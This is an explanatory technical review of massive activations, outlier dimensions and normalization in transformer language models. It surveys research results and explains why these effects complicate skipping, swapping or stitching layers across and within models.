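# Massive Activations, Outlier Dimensions and Normalization as Obstacles to Connecting Language Models Through the Residual Stream

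## What would it mean for layers or models to share a residual stream format?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its stacked layers pass information along in a list of numbers for each piece, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so all the layers of a model may use one common format. If they do, one could skip or reorder layers without much damage. A stronger assumption is that separately trained models also use nearly the same format, up to some simple conversion. One might then run a text through the lower half of one model and the upper half of another. A few extreme values in the stream, and the normalization steps that rescale it, pose problems for both assumptions.

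### The residual stream

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a table. Each of the d entries is a coordinate, or dimension. The width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and it is the same at every layer within a model.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each token, it compares the query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Several of these "heads" run in parallel. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It uses matrix multiplication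 to expand the vector, usually to three or four times d dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, and uses matrix multiplication again to return to d dimensions. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers and so 64 blocks.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Write h for the vector of one token. In the design known as pre-norm, each block computes

h_next = h + F(Norm(h))

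where Norm rescales the vector to a standard size and F is the block's own computation (for attention, F also takes in the normalized vectors of earlier tokens). Starting from the embedding h₀ and applying this n times gives

hₙ = h₀ + F₁(Norm(h₀)) + F₂(Norm(h₁)) + … + Fₙ(Norm(hₙ₋₁)).

The vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything the blocks below have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with each block reading from it through one matrix and writing to it through another. Whatever a block writes stays there until a later block adds the opposite. This is the best reason to expect a common format inside a model, since the input of layer 20 contains the output of layer 5 as an unaltered term of the sum. It also means that a huge value, once written,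 remains in the stream at every later depth unless a block cancels it.

Pre-norm is the default in modern language models, according to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), but *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several exceptions. Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of each block, and OLMo 2 normalizes only the output, so its update is h + Norm(F(h)). The model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs further from the standard design by keeping several parallel streams and mixing them with a learned matrix at every step. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not apply directly to such models. The language-model experiments described below all used single-stream models.

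### Normalization

Two versions of Norm are in common use. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the d entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale g and a learned offset b to each coordinate k:

LayerNorm(h)ₖ = gₖ · (hₖ − μ) / σ + bₖ

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the subtraction did little good and dropped it. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries instead:

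RMSNorm(h)ₖ = gₖ · hₖ / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

In the tests reported in "Root Mean Square Layer Normalization", RMSNorm worked about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. The Llama models use RMSNorm.

Both versions discard the overall size of the vector, because doubling every entry of h also doubles the divisor. A block in a pre-norm model therefore responds only to the direction of the stream (for LayerNorm, the direction after the mean is subtracted), and a contribution of fixed size has less effect as the stream's norm grows. All the coordinates also share one divisor, so a single very large entry shrinks every other entry in the normalized copy.

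The learned scale g can be folded into the weight matrix W that always follows it, because multiplying coordinate k by gₖ and then applying W gives the same result as multiplying column k of W by gₖ beforehand. What remains of RMSNorm has no learned parameters. LayerNorm's mean subtraction is also a matrix multiplication. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024), which shrinks models by deleting rows and columns of their matrices, moves this subtraction back into the embedding table and the output matrices of the preceding blocks, turning a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm one.

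The scale g can be folded into the weights of the block that reads the stream, so it belongs to that block. A model's layers share the raw stream, but because each has its own g, two layers may receive exactly the same vector and still weight its coordinates very differently.

### Why separately trained models need a map

Ashkboos and colleagues proved that the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with its scales folded in can be rotated without changing the model's predictions, if the weights are adjusted to match. The rotation can be any orthogonal matrix Q, which may also include a reflection. Q preserves the length of every vector, so RMSNorm(Qh) = Q · RMSNorm(h). The adjustment multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding table, by Q, and every matrix that reads from it, including the one that produces the final predictions, by the inverse of Q. The stream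 then holds Qh instead of h, and each block undoes the rotation as it reads, performs its original computation, and rotates its output as it writes.

Every coordinate of the rotated model holds a different mixture of the old ones, yet the two models behave identically. The training loss depends on a model's predictions, so in theory nothing pushes two training runs towards the same choice of Q. However, *ARO* (2026) stresses that the invariance holds only if a model's embeddings, layers and output head all share a single rotation. The layers of one model therefore share a coordinate system by construction, while nothing makes two models share one. This is why experiments on joining models usually need a map between coordinate systems, while experiments on exchanging layers usually don't.

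Two findings weaken the claim that residual stream coordinates are arbitrary. LayerNorm treats the direction along which all coordinates are equal differently from the others, so rotating its input does not always just rotate its output, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. More importantly, individual coordinates do turn out to be special in trained models. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each dimension separately. Models would still need a map between them, because two models could both favour single coordinates and still put the same information in different ones.

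*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models trained separately on different languages. It fitted the best rotation from one model's vectors to the other's, then checked whether each vector's nearest neighbor in the other model was the correct match. With the rotation, matching was far more accurate than with the raw vectors at every layer, and for English and French it succeeded 98.1% of the time at layer 8. Rotation is not always enough, because the scale of the stream also differs between models and between layers. *NinaXander* (2026), a project that joins frozen language models of different families, therefore standardizes each dimension before converting one model's vectors into the other's coordinates.

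### Stitching

A stitch is a map that carries the residual stream at one layer into another layer, of the same model or a different one, so that computation can continue there. The simplest stitch is the identity connection, which hands the vector over unchanged. The usual next step is an affine map,

T(h) = P · h + b

with a matrix P and a fixed vector b, both fitted to data. P need not be square, so the two models may differ in width.

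The method comes from computer vision. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with the first layers of other networks. When activations passed unchanged from one part to the other, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of images. Lenc and Vedaldi then trained a linear stitching layer between the parts to minimize classification error, keeping all other layers fixed. AlexNet alone misclassified 43% of images. With lower layers from a network trained on the same images, the hybrid misclassified 43% when the parts were joined after the first layer and 50% when they were joined after the fifth. With lower layers from a network trained to recognize places, it misclassified 65% when the parts were joined after the fifth layer.

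Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, gave model stitching its present form. They defined the stitching penalty as the lowest loss a stitched model can reach using any map of an allowed type, minus the loss of the original model that supplies the top layers. The allowed maps have to be simple, or the stitch could learn the task by itself. As a check, they stitched an untrained random network to a trained one and got a high penalty, as expected. They also pointed out that connecting two networks directly fails even when they differ only in the order of their neurons. For transformers, they proposed applying the same linear map to every token. This matters when a few tokens have vectors very different from the rest, because one matrix must work for all of them.

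Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger models of the same family. They minimized the mean squared difference between the mapped vector and the real one, since training on next-token prediction would have taken a lot of compute. The losses varied a good deal between model pairs. A lower squared error does not guarantee better predictions. In a related experiment on flipped images, Lenc and Vedaldi had already found that the map with the smaller reconstruction error gave the worse classifier in deeper layers.

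### Three claims under one name

"Shared format" can stand for three claims of very different strength, and evidence for one often gets quoted in support of another.

The strongest claim is that layers can use each other's output unchanged. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett et al., 2024) tested this by, for example, feeding the output of layer 4 of Llama 2 7B straight into layer 6, without retraining. Models still worked fairly well when middle layers were skipped or swapped with their neighbours, but not when the first or last few were. Performance collapsed when the middle layers were replaced with copies of the centre one, which did more harm than removing them. The middle layers therefore most likely share a format but perform different functions.

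*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes replacement, which copies one layer's weights into another's place, from interchange, which swaps two layers so that both still run. The two tests can rank layers differently. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layers chosen by the interchange test did several times less damage than removing those chosen by the replacement test, while in Llama-3.1-8B the choice of test made no difference to the damage. A failed replacement might mean that the copied layer cannot use the stream at its new depth, or that it can but computes something different from the layer it replaced. Skipping and reordering layers give somewhat better evidence about format, though these tests also change both the computation and the layers' inputs.

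**Affine match.** A weaker claim is that two streams agree after an affine map converts one into the other. Direct exchange implies this trivially, because the identity is an affine map. The converse fails, since a rotated copy of a model matches the original perfectly, but only after a map undoes the rotation. Most stitching studies fit the map to activations or to task loss, but Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed computing it from the embedding tables of two models with the same vocabulary. They used such a map to move a sentiment classifier from one model to another, and in 30% of cases it reached 70% accuracy on film reviews without any training. This result is suggestive, but it is far from a general-purpose conversion.

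The weakest claim is that two sets of vectors have a high **similarity score**, such as cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) or centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of activations vary over the same inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1. No computation passes from one network to the other, and the score can mislead in both directions. Bansal and colleagues found that stitching together image networks that differed only in their random starting point raised error by at most 3%, while their CKA varied and could fall to 0. They also noted that adding a thousand random, useless coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA, whereas a stitch can ignore them. Garcia's results show the opposite mistake. When CKA was used to choose one layer of Qwen3-8B to delete, removing that layer raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%.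 Removing the layer chosen by the interchange test raised it by 2.5%.

### Where extreme values come in

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied attention sinks and massive activations, which tend to occur together in transformers. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A massive activation is an extreme value, often hundreds or thousands of times the typical one, that occurs in a few fixed coordinates at a few tokens, most often the first in the sequence. An outlier dimension is a coordinate with unusually large values or variance across many or most tokens.

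These values can interfere with each kind of shared format in a different way. Massive activations are present at some depths and absent at others, so a layer moved to a new depth may receive inputs that, once normalized, are unlike any it was trained on. The coordinates that hold them differ between models, and fitting an affine map by squared error gives heavy weight to the largest entries, whether or not those entries matter for prediction. A similarity score may mostly reflect whether a few coordinates agree. These effects follow from the arithmetic, but it is harder to say whether they explain the failures researchers have seen, because few stitching studies have tested outliers as the cause.

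## What are massive activations and outlier dimensions, and how do they differ between models?

Researchers often use overlapping names for massive activations and outlier dimensions, but the difference matters for stitching. A massive activation changes the vectors of perhaps two tokens in a passage, while an outlier dimension affects nearly all of them. Many models also have a third kind of extreme value, an outlier dimension that appears only near the last layer and pushes the model towards predicting common words.

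### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They fed short sentences to Llama 2 7B and examined the residual stream at a middle layer. The roughly 40,000 numbers there for each sentence had a median magnitude of about 0.2, but up to four had magnitudes of roughly 2,600, 1,500, 800 and 500. These were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or newline. In a text with neither, only the first token had them.

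Sun, Chen and colleagues use a deliberately loose definition, in which an activation is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. They found massive activations in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi-2, MPT, Falcon and GPT-2.

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each through several models to find where massive activations occur. Within a model, the coordinates did not depend on the text, but they differed between models. In Llama 2 13B, massive activations occur at coordinates 2100 and 4743, and the largest value is about 3,000 times the median. In Mixtral 8x7B, they occur at 2070 and 3398, with values up to 7,100 and a median of 0.3. In Llama 2 70B, some values exceed 15,000. Mistral 7B also has massive activations at coordinate 2070, which the researchers took as a hint that Mixtral's developers had started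 from Mistral's weights.

The tokens that carry massive activations also differ between models. In Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token has them. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or newline has them too. In Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Falcon 40B and Phi-2, they also appear on other punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". Sun, Chen and colleagues offered a plausible explanation. Every later token can attend to the first one, so it's a convenient place to store information used throughout the text. Punctuation marks have little meaning to overwrite, so little is lost by storing information there.

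Massive activations are also typically present only in a certain range of layers. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the output of layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink before the end of the model.

### Do models need these values?

The values barely change from one text to another. In Llama 2 7B, the largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Values this stable carry little information about any particular text, but the model may still rely on them as constants.

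Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the role of massive activations by changing them at the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm, nor did replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other sequences, which left perplexity at 5.47. Llama 2 13B behaved the same way. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases, meaning fixed numbers that the model adds regardless of the input.

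A small GPT-2 trained with an extra learned key and value in each attention head performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but developed no massive activations. The extra key and value gave attention a built-in constant, so the result fits the idea that models create massive activations because they need a constant.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zero and mean tests on many more models. Substituting the mean was harmless almost everywhere, so the values do seem to be close to constant in most models. The effect of zeroing them varied enormously:

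| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | After zeroing massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |

In GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, zeroing the massive activations changed perplexity by less than 1%. Even closely related models can differ, as the two Gemma 3 models in the table do. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would harm, though it tended to do more harm when massive activations rise and fall abruptly. They also found that the extra key and value, which had removed massive activations from GPT-2, did not remove them from a Llama-style model with a billion parameters.

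Losing these values in a stitch would therefore probably break Llama 2 7B but hardly affect GPT-2, so a stitching failure in one model is weak evidence about what would happen in another.

### Outlier dimensions at most tokens

Work on outlier dimensions began earlier, with BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In 2021 Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT depends heavily on a handful of coordinates. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated the result in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. They looked for outliers in the learned scale and offset weights of the LayerNorm at the end of each layer. A coordinate qualified if these weights were unusually large consistently across layers, and if zeroing them harmed the model far more than zeroing the weights of other coordinates.

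BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. Disabling both by zeroing 48 of the model's 110 million parameters cut its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random coordinates had no effect.

Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the values in these two coordinates correlates with how common the token is in the training data, much more strongly than for random coordinates. The correlation is strongest in the middle layers for coordinate 381 and in the early layers for coordinate 308. When they disabled both coordinates, BERT predicted common words more often and rare words less often. Outlier dimensions of this kind therefore carry some information about the text, unlike the near-constant values that Sun, Chen and colleagues found in Llama 2.

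Dettmers and colleagues came across outlier dimensions in 2022 while trying to store language models in 8-bit numbers, and defined them by activations instead of weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a version of this definition to Llama 2, counting a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which hold massive activations.

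The distinction between massive activations and outlier dimensions depends partly on how outlier dimensions are defined. Coordinate 2100 of Llama 2 13B holds massive activations but is not an outlier dimension by the activation test. However, Zhao and colleagues reported in 2023 that one of the model's normalization weights is abnormally large at exactly that coordinate, and that zeroing that weight cripples the model. Someone searching the weights might therefore class the coordinate with BERT's outlier dimensions.

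Massive activations and outlier dimensions may also overlap in function. BERT's attention often concentrates on punctuation and on the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, much like the attention sinks of later models. In the example Puccetti and colleagues plotted, this pattern disappeared when they disabled the outlier dimensions.

### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight more recent models. They gave each model the first 100 words of each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and had it predict the next token. They called a coordinate an outlier if its median value over all the passages was among the most extreme 1% of values in that layer. The models had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates.

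Zeroing the outlier dimensions substantially lowered accuracy in most of the models. Pythia-12B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and Qwen2.5 14B's fell from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. The models that lost accuracy also predicted a wider range of tokens, with Pythia going from 7,504 different predictions to 11,116. When only Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions were kept and everything else was zeroed, it predicted just 195 different tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

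Macocco and colleagues therefore describe these coordinates as a standing bias towards common words. Even when Pythia correctly predicted "States", its outlier dimensions strongly favoured "the", and the other 5,084 coordinates outweighed them. The bias is a sensible default because a few words make up a large share of English text.

Five of the eight models behaved like this. Gemma 2 9B and OPT-13B had only a few outlier dimensions in the last layer and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy without them. StableLM 12B depended on its outlier dimensions, but they didn't favour any recognizable set of common words.

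Most of these coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers, and the last layers contained no massive activations. The effect on word choice is also the reverse of that in BERT, where disabling the outliers made common words more likely. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from differences in model type or in the definition of an outlier, but no experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

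### Locations and sizes in five model families

We can also measure a spike by the length and direction of a token's whole vector. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) ran 1,000 passages through Llama 2 7B and collected every vector longer than 500, from all layers and positions. The average angle between two of them was only 3.1 degrees, so the vectors of spiking tokens point in almost the same direction regardless of the token or layer. We would expect this if two coordinates with nearly fixed values make up almost all of each vector's length.

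In most models, whether a token produces a massive activation depends more on its position than on its identity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text. In seven models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, over 98% of the tokens produced massive activations there but rarely did so elsewhere. The exceptions were mostly rare characters that the models had hardly seen in training.

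In some models, massive activations appear only when the text is preceded by a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many tokenizers add. Owen and colleagues found this in the first Gemma 7B and in Gemma 2. In Gemma 3, the massive activations persisted without the token but were much smaller.

Reports conflict on whether Mistral spikes at the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues, who left out the BOS token, listed the first token among Mistral 7B's spike tokens. Wang and colleagues saw no spike among the initial tokens and suspected that the cause was Mistral's attention, which covers only a limited window of recent tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) locates Mistral's massive activations at the BOS token and doesn't list Mistral among the families that spike on whatever token comes first. Whether a BOS token was present could therefore explain Wang and colleagues' result more simply,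 but it doesn't explain why Sun, Chen and colleagues saw a spike without one.

The table below compares five model families. It includes two maxima from *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a study of how models represent words and their grammatical forms. Some sizes measure a single coordinate and others measure the length of a whole vector, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Location of the spikes | Spike tokens | Reported size | Source |
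|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | One direction (average angle 1.5° in GPT-2 Medium) | First token | Vector lengths above 3,000 (Medium) | Sun, Chen and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Pythia | One direction (average angle 8.0° in Pythia-160M) | First token, full stop | Vector lengths above 200 (160M) | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | Coordinates 1415 and 2533 | First token, first full stop or newline | Single values up to 2,622 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
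| Llama 2 13B | Coordinates 2100 and 4743 | First token | Single values up to 1,264 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | One direction, nearly 90° from that of Llama 2 7B | First token | Single values up to 30–40, at ordinary words only | Wang and colleagues; Sun, Canziani and colleagues; Li and Subramani |
| Qwen2.5 | One direction (average angle 1.0° in the 1.5B model) | First token | Single values up to about 8,000 (1.5B) | Wang and colleagues; Sun, Canziani and colleagues; Li and Subramani |
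| Gemma 2 | A few fixed coordinates | BOS token | Single values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median | Owen and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | A few fixed coordinates | First token, punctuation and some ordinary words (4B and 12B) | Single values above 65,536 | Owen and colleagues |

### Why reported sizes conflict

When Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of its vocabulary spiked at the first position. This conflicts with a face-value reading of Li and Subramani's figures, which suggest that Qwen2.5-1.5B has massive activations and Llama 3 8B does not.

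The most likely explanation is that the two studies counted different tokens. Li and Subramani recorded vectors only at the words they wanted to classify, which in English were nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama 3's tokenizer normally puts a BOS token before the text. The spike occurs on that token, which isn't a word and so never enters the sample. Qwen2.5's tokenizer doesn't add one, so when a sentence starts with a noun, the spike occurs on the noun, and the sample includes it.

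*Model Internal Sleuthing* doesn't discuss this explanation, but its other results are consistent with it. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single direction accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the sample, which suggests extreme values. This was not the case in Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. The standard tokenizers of GPT-2 and Pythia add no BOS token either, while Gemma 2's does. OLMo 2 also showed no such concentration, but that may be because it lacks massive activations, as Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo 2 7B. Rerunning the study with a BOS token in front of every sentence would test this explanation.

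Training also affects the size of massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one setting at a time. The largest activation in the standard version was 3,818. Turning off weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, raised this to 12,275, while training on twice as much text lowered it to 1,848. Perplexity changed far less, from 10.1 in the standard version to 10.4 without weight decay and 9.5 with the extra text, so the size of a model's largest activations is a poor indicator of its quality.

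The size of massive activations can also depend on the layer. In Llama 2, it stays roughly constant through the middle layers, but Owen and colleagues report that it grows with depth in Gemma 2 2B and several Gemma 3 models. The largest values in Gemma 3 exceed the maximum of the common 16-bit floating-point format and turn into infinities, so Owen and colleagues had to run the model in 32-bit arithmetic to measure them.

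### What recurs and what is peculiar to one model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues list five properties of massive activations that recur across models and prompts. They appear only in intermediate layers, in a few coordinates and at a few tokens. The affected coordinates spike together, and the ratios between their values stay almost fixed.

The most consistent of these properties is that massive activations occur in only a few fixed coordinates, which Owen and colleagues confirmed in all the families they tested. Their restriction to intermediate layers is less consistent, since the first Gemma 7B has a spike in its last layer. The token that most consistently carries massive activations is a BOS token at the start of the text, where *House of Cards* found them in every family it examined (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2). However, OLMo 2 7B is a capable model that does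 not have massive activations.

The coordinate numbers of outlier dimensions differ between models, and they can change when someone trains the same design again. Puccetti and colleagues examined a second BERT-base, which other researchers had trained from a different random start. Its outlier dimensions were 218 and 674, rather than the first model's 308 and 381. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, has 77 and 588. The directions of massive activations seem just as arbitrary. Wang and colleagues found that these directions are nearly 90 degrees apart in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

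Further training hardly changes a model's spike direction. Wang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version and three versions tuned for programming, and found very small angles between their spike directions. In Pythia-1B, the direction had settled gradually during the original training. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that the sizes and positions of massive activations mostly survive fine-tuning, although Mixtral's newline token stopped spiking.

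The direction is so stable that Wang and colleagues propose using it to trace a model's origin. By this measure, Llama 3.1 continues from Llama 3, and the chatbot Vicuna 1.5 descends from Llama 2 rather than from earlier Vicunas. Both findings match the published training details.

An angle of 90 degrees between the spike directions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 is what chance would produce, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost always lie within a few degrees of a right angle. The angle also doesn't show that the two models use their spikes for different purposes, since rotating a model's residual stream changes the spike direction without changing what the model does.

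For stitching, this means that a model and its fine-tuned versions already have their spikes in the same dimensions. Separately trained models have them in different dimensions, but an affine map can correct this by turning one direction into another. Differences in which tokens have spikes are harder to correct. For example, Llama 2 7B has a massive activation at the first full stop of a text, while Llama 2 13B has none there. An affine map from the larger model to the smaller one would have to produce that spike from other features that distinguish the first full stop in the larger model's activations.

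## How does a transformer create, carry and cancel massive activations?

Massive activations appear mostly in the middle layers because one or two early blocks write them into the residual stream and a few late blocks cancel them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this by comparing the largest values in the stream after each block with those in the block's own output.

### From step-up to step-down blocks

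Before the step-up block, a spike token's vector is about as large as any other. The step-up block outputs extreme values in a few coordinates, and the residual connection adds them to the stream. Later blocks typically write values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those coordinates, so the spike hardly changes. Near the end of the model, one or more step-down blocks output values about as large as the spike but with the opposite sign, which returns those coordinates to their normal size.

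Sun, Canziani and colleagues number blocks rather than layers, giving attention blocks odd numbers and feed-forward blocks even numbers. In Llama 2 7B, the step-up block is block 4 of 64, the feed-forward block of layer 2. The step-down block is block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-up layers | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 2 of 32 | 62 |
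| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 4 of 40 | 78, 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 4 | 2 of 32 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 4 and 5 of 28 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 5 of 48 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 7 of 36 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 7 of 40 | 79 |

*House of Cards* traced Llama 3 8B's spikes to the feed-forward block of layer 2, and the step-up entry for that model is based on this finding. The spikes start later in larger Llama models, in layer 4 of 80 in Llama 3 70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B.

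Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block, but in four of the seven models attention blocks do at least some of the cancelling. The relative depth of the step-up ranges from 6% in Llama 2 7B to 19% in Qwen3 8B. A stitch that pairs layers by relative depth could therefore join a stream with spikes to one without, as it would at 10% depth in these two models.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

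Feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models use three matrices:

F(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · h) ⊙ (W_up · h))

Here h is one token's normalized vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) acts as a gate. It is close to x when x is large and positive, and close to 0 when x is large and negative.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, for spike tokens in the step-up and step-down blocks of Llama 2 7B, SiLU barely changes the direction or length of W_gate · h. They therefore replaced SiLU(x) with x. Write aᵢ and uᵢ for row i of W_gate and W_up. Entry i of the intermediate vector is then the product (aᵢ · h)(uᵢ · h), and coordinate k of the output is

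F(h)ₖ ≈ Σᵢ W_down[k,i] (aᵢ · h)(uᵢ · h) = hᵀUₖh, with Uₖ = Σᵢ W_down[k,i] aᵢuᵢᵀ.

Each output coordinate has its own matrix Uₖ. Since hᵀUₖh equals hᵀUₖᵀh, only the symmetric part Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2 matters. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so the output is a sum of squared projections of h onto them, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. In spike coordinates, one eigenvalue λₖ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If s is its eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then

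F(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)².

With its learned scale folded into the weights, RMSNorm gives every vector the length √d. The projection s · h is therefore √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between h and s, and

F(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ · d · cos²θ.

The last line of the derivation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* instead reads λ√d · cos θ, which is a slip because squaring the projection squares both of its factors. The square makes the block more selective. A token whose cosine with s is 0.1 gets 1% of the output of a perfectly aligned token, rather than the 10% given by the printed formula.

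All the spike coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together, and their eigenvalues fix the ratio between any two of them. Few coordinates spike because few of the matrices Uₖ are large. In Llama 2 7B, the exceptionally large ones occur only in the step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B, they belong to coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062, which are the ones that spike in that model.

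The weights also suggest why one eigenvalue dominates. For the spike coordinates, W_down has abnormally large entries at certain positions i, and the corresponding rows aᵢ and uᵢ are nearly parallel. The symmetric part of aᵢuᵢᵀ generally has two nonzero eigenvalues, but one of them vanishes when aᵢ and uᵢ are parallel.

*House of Cards* tested how much depends on these few rows. It ranked the intermediate entries of the step-up block by size, using the BOS token as input, then zeroed the rows of W_gate and W_up that produce the top five, about 0.0005% of the parameters of Llama 3 8B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.75 to 104.57. Keeping only those rows and zeroing the rest of the two matrices raised it only to 10.15 and lowered average accuracy on five tests from 73.0% to 71.0%. Writing the spike therefore seems to be this block's main contribution in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 70B,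 keeping only the top five rows lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 59.4%, so the other rows matter more there.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models without gated feed-forward blocks, and all of them still developed massive activations. With a conventional two-matrix block, the largest value was 3,369, close to the 3,818 in the standard gated model. With a purely linear block or with attention blocks alone, the largest value was under 700, and the values built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

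### Which tokens trigger the amplifier

A token spikes when its vector points along s as it enters the step-up block. The first token of a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, with a weight of 1, in every head. An attention block therefore multiplies this token's normalized vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, these matrices turn almost any first token's vector towards s.

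Full stops and newlines also develop activations in the same direction, through a similar process. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of learned RMSNorm scales, so they are unusually large after normalization. In many early heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does.

An experiment in *House of Cards* shows that an earlier token can prevent a later one from spiking. Mistral 7B had its spike at the first full stop when there was no BOS token, but at the BOS token instead when the input started with one. When the BOS token came after the full stop, both spiked. A plausible explanation is that a full stop attends less to itself when it can attend to an earlier BOS token.

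### One layer, one coordinate?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives normalization a larger role in the origin of spikes in Qwen3-4B. In the layers before layer 7, the RMSNorm ahead of the feed-forward block produces vectors of similar length for all tokens. At layer 7, the first token's vector is much longer than the others because more of it lies in the coordinates with the largest learned scales. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. This is compatible with the quadratic account, which folds those scales into W_gate and W_up.

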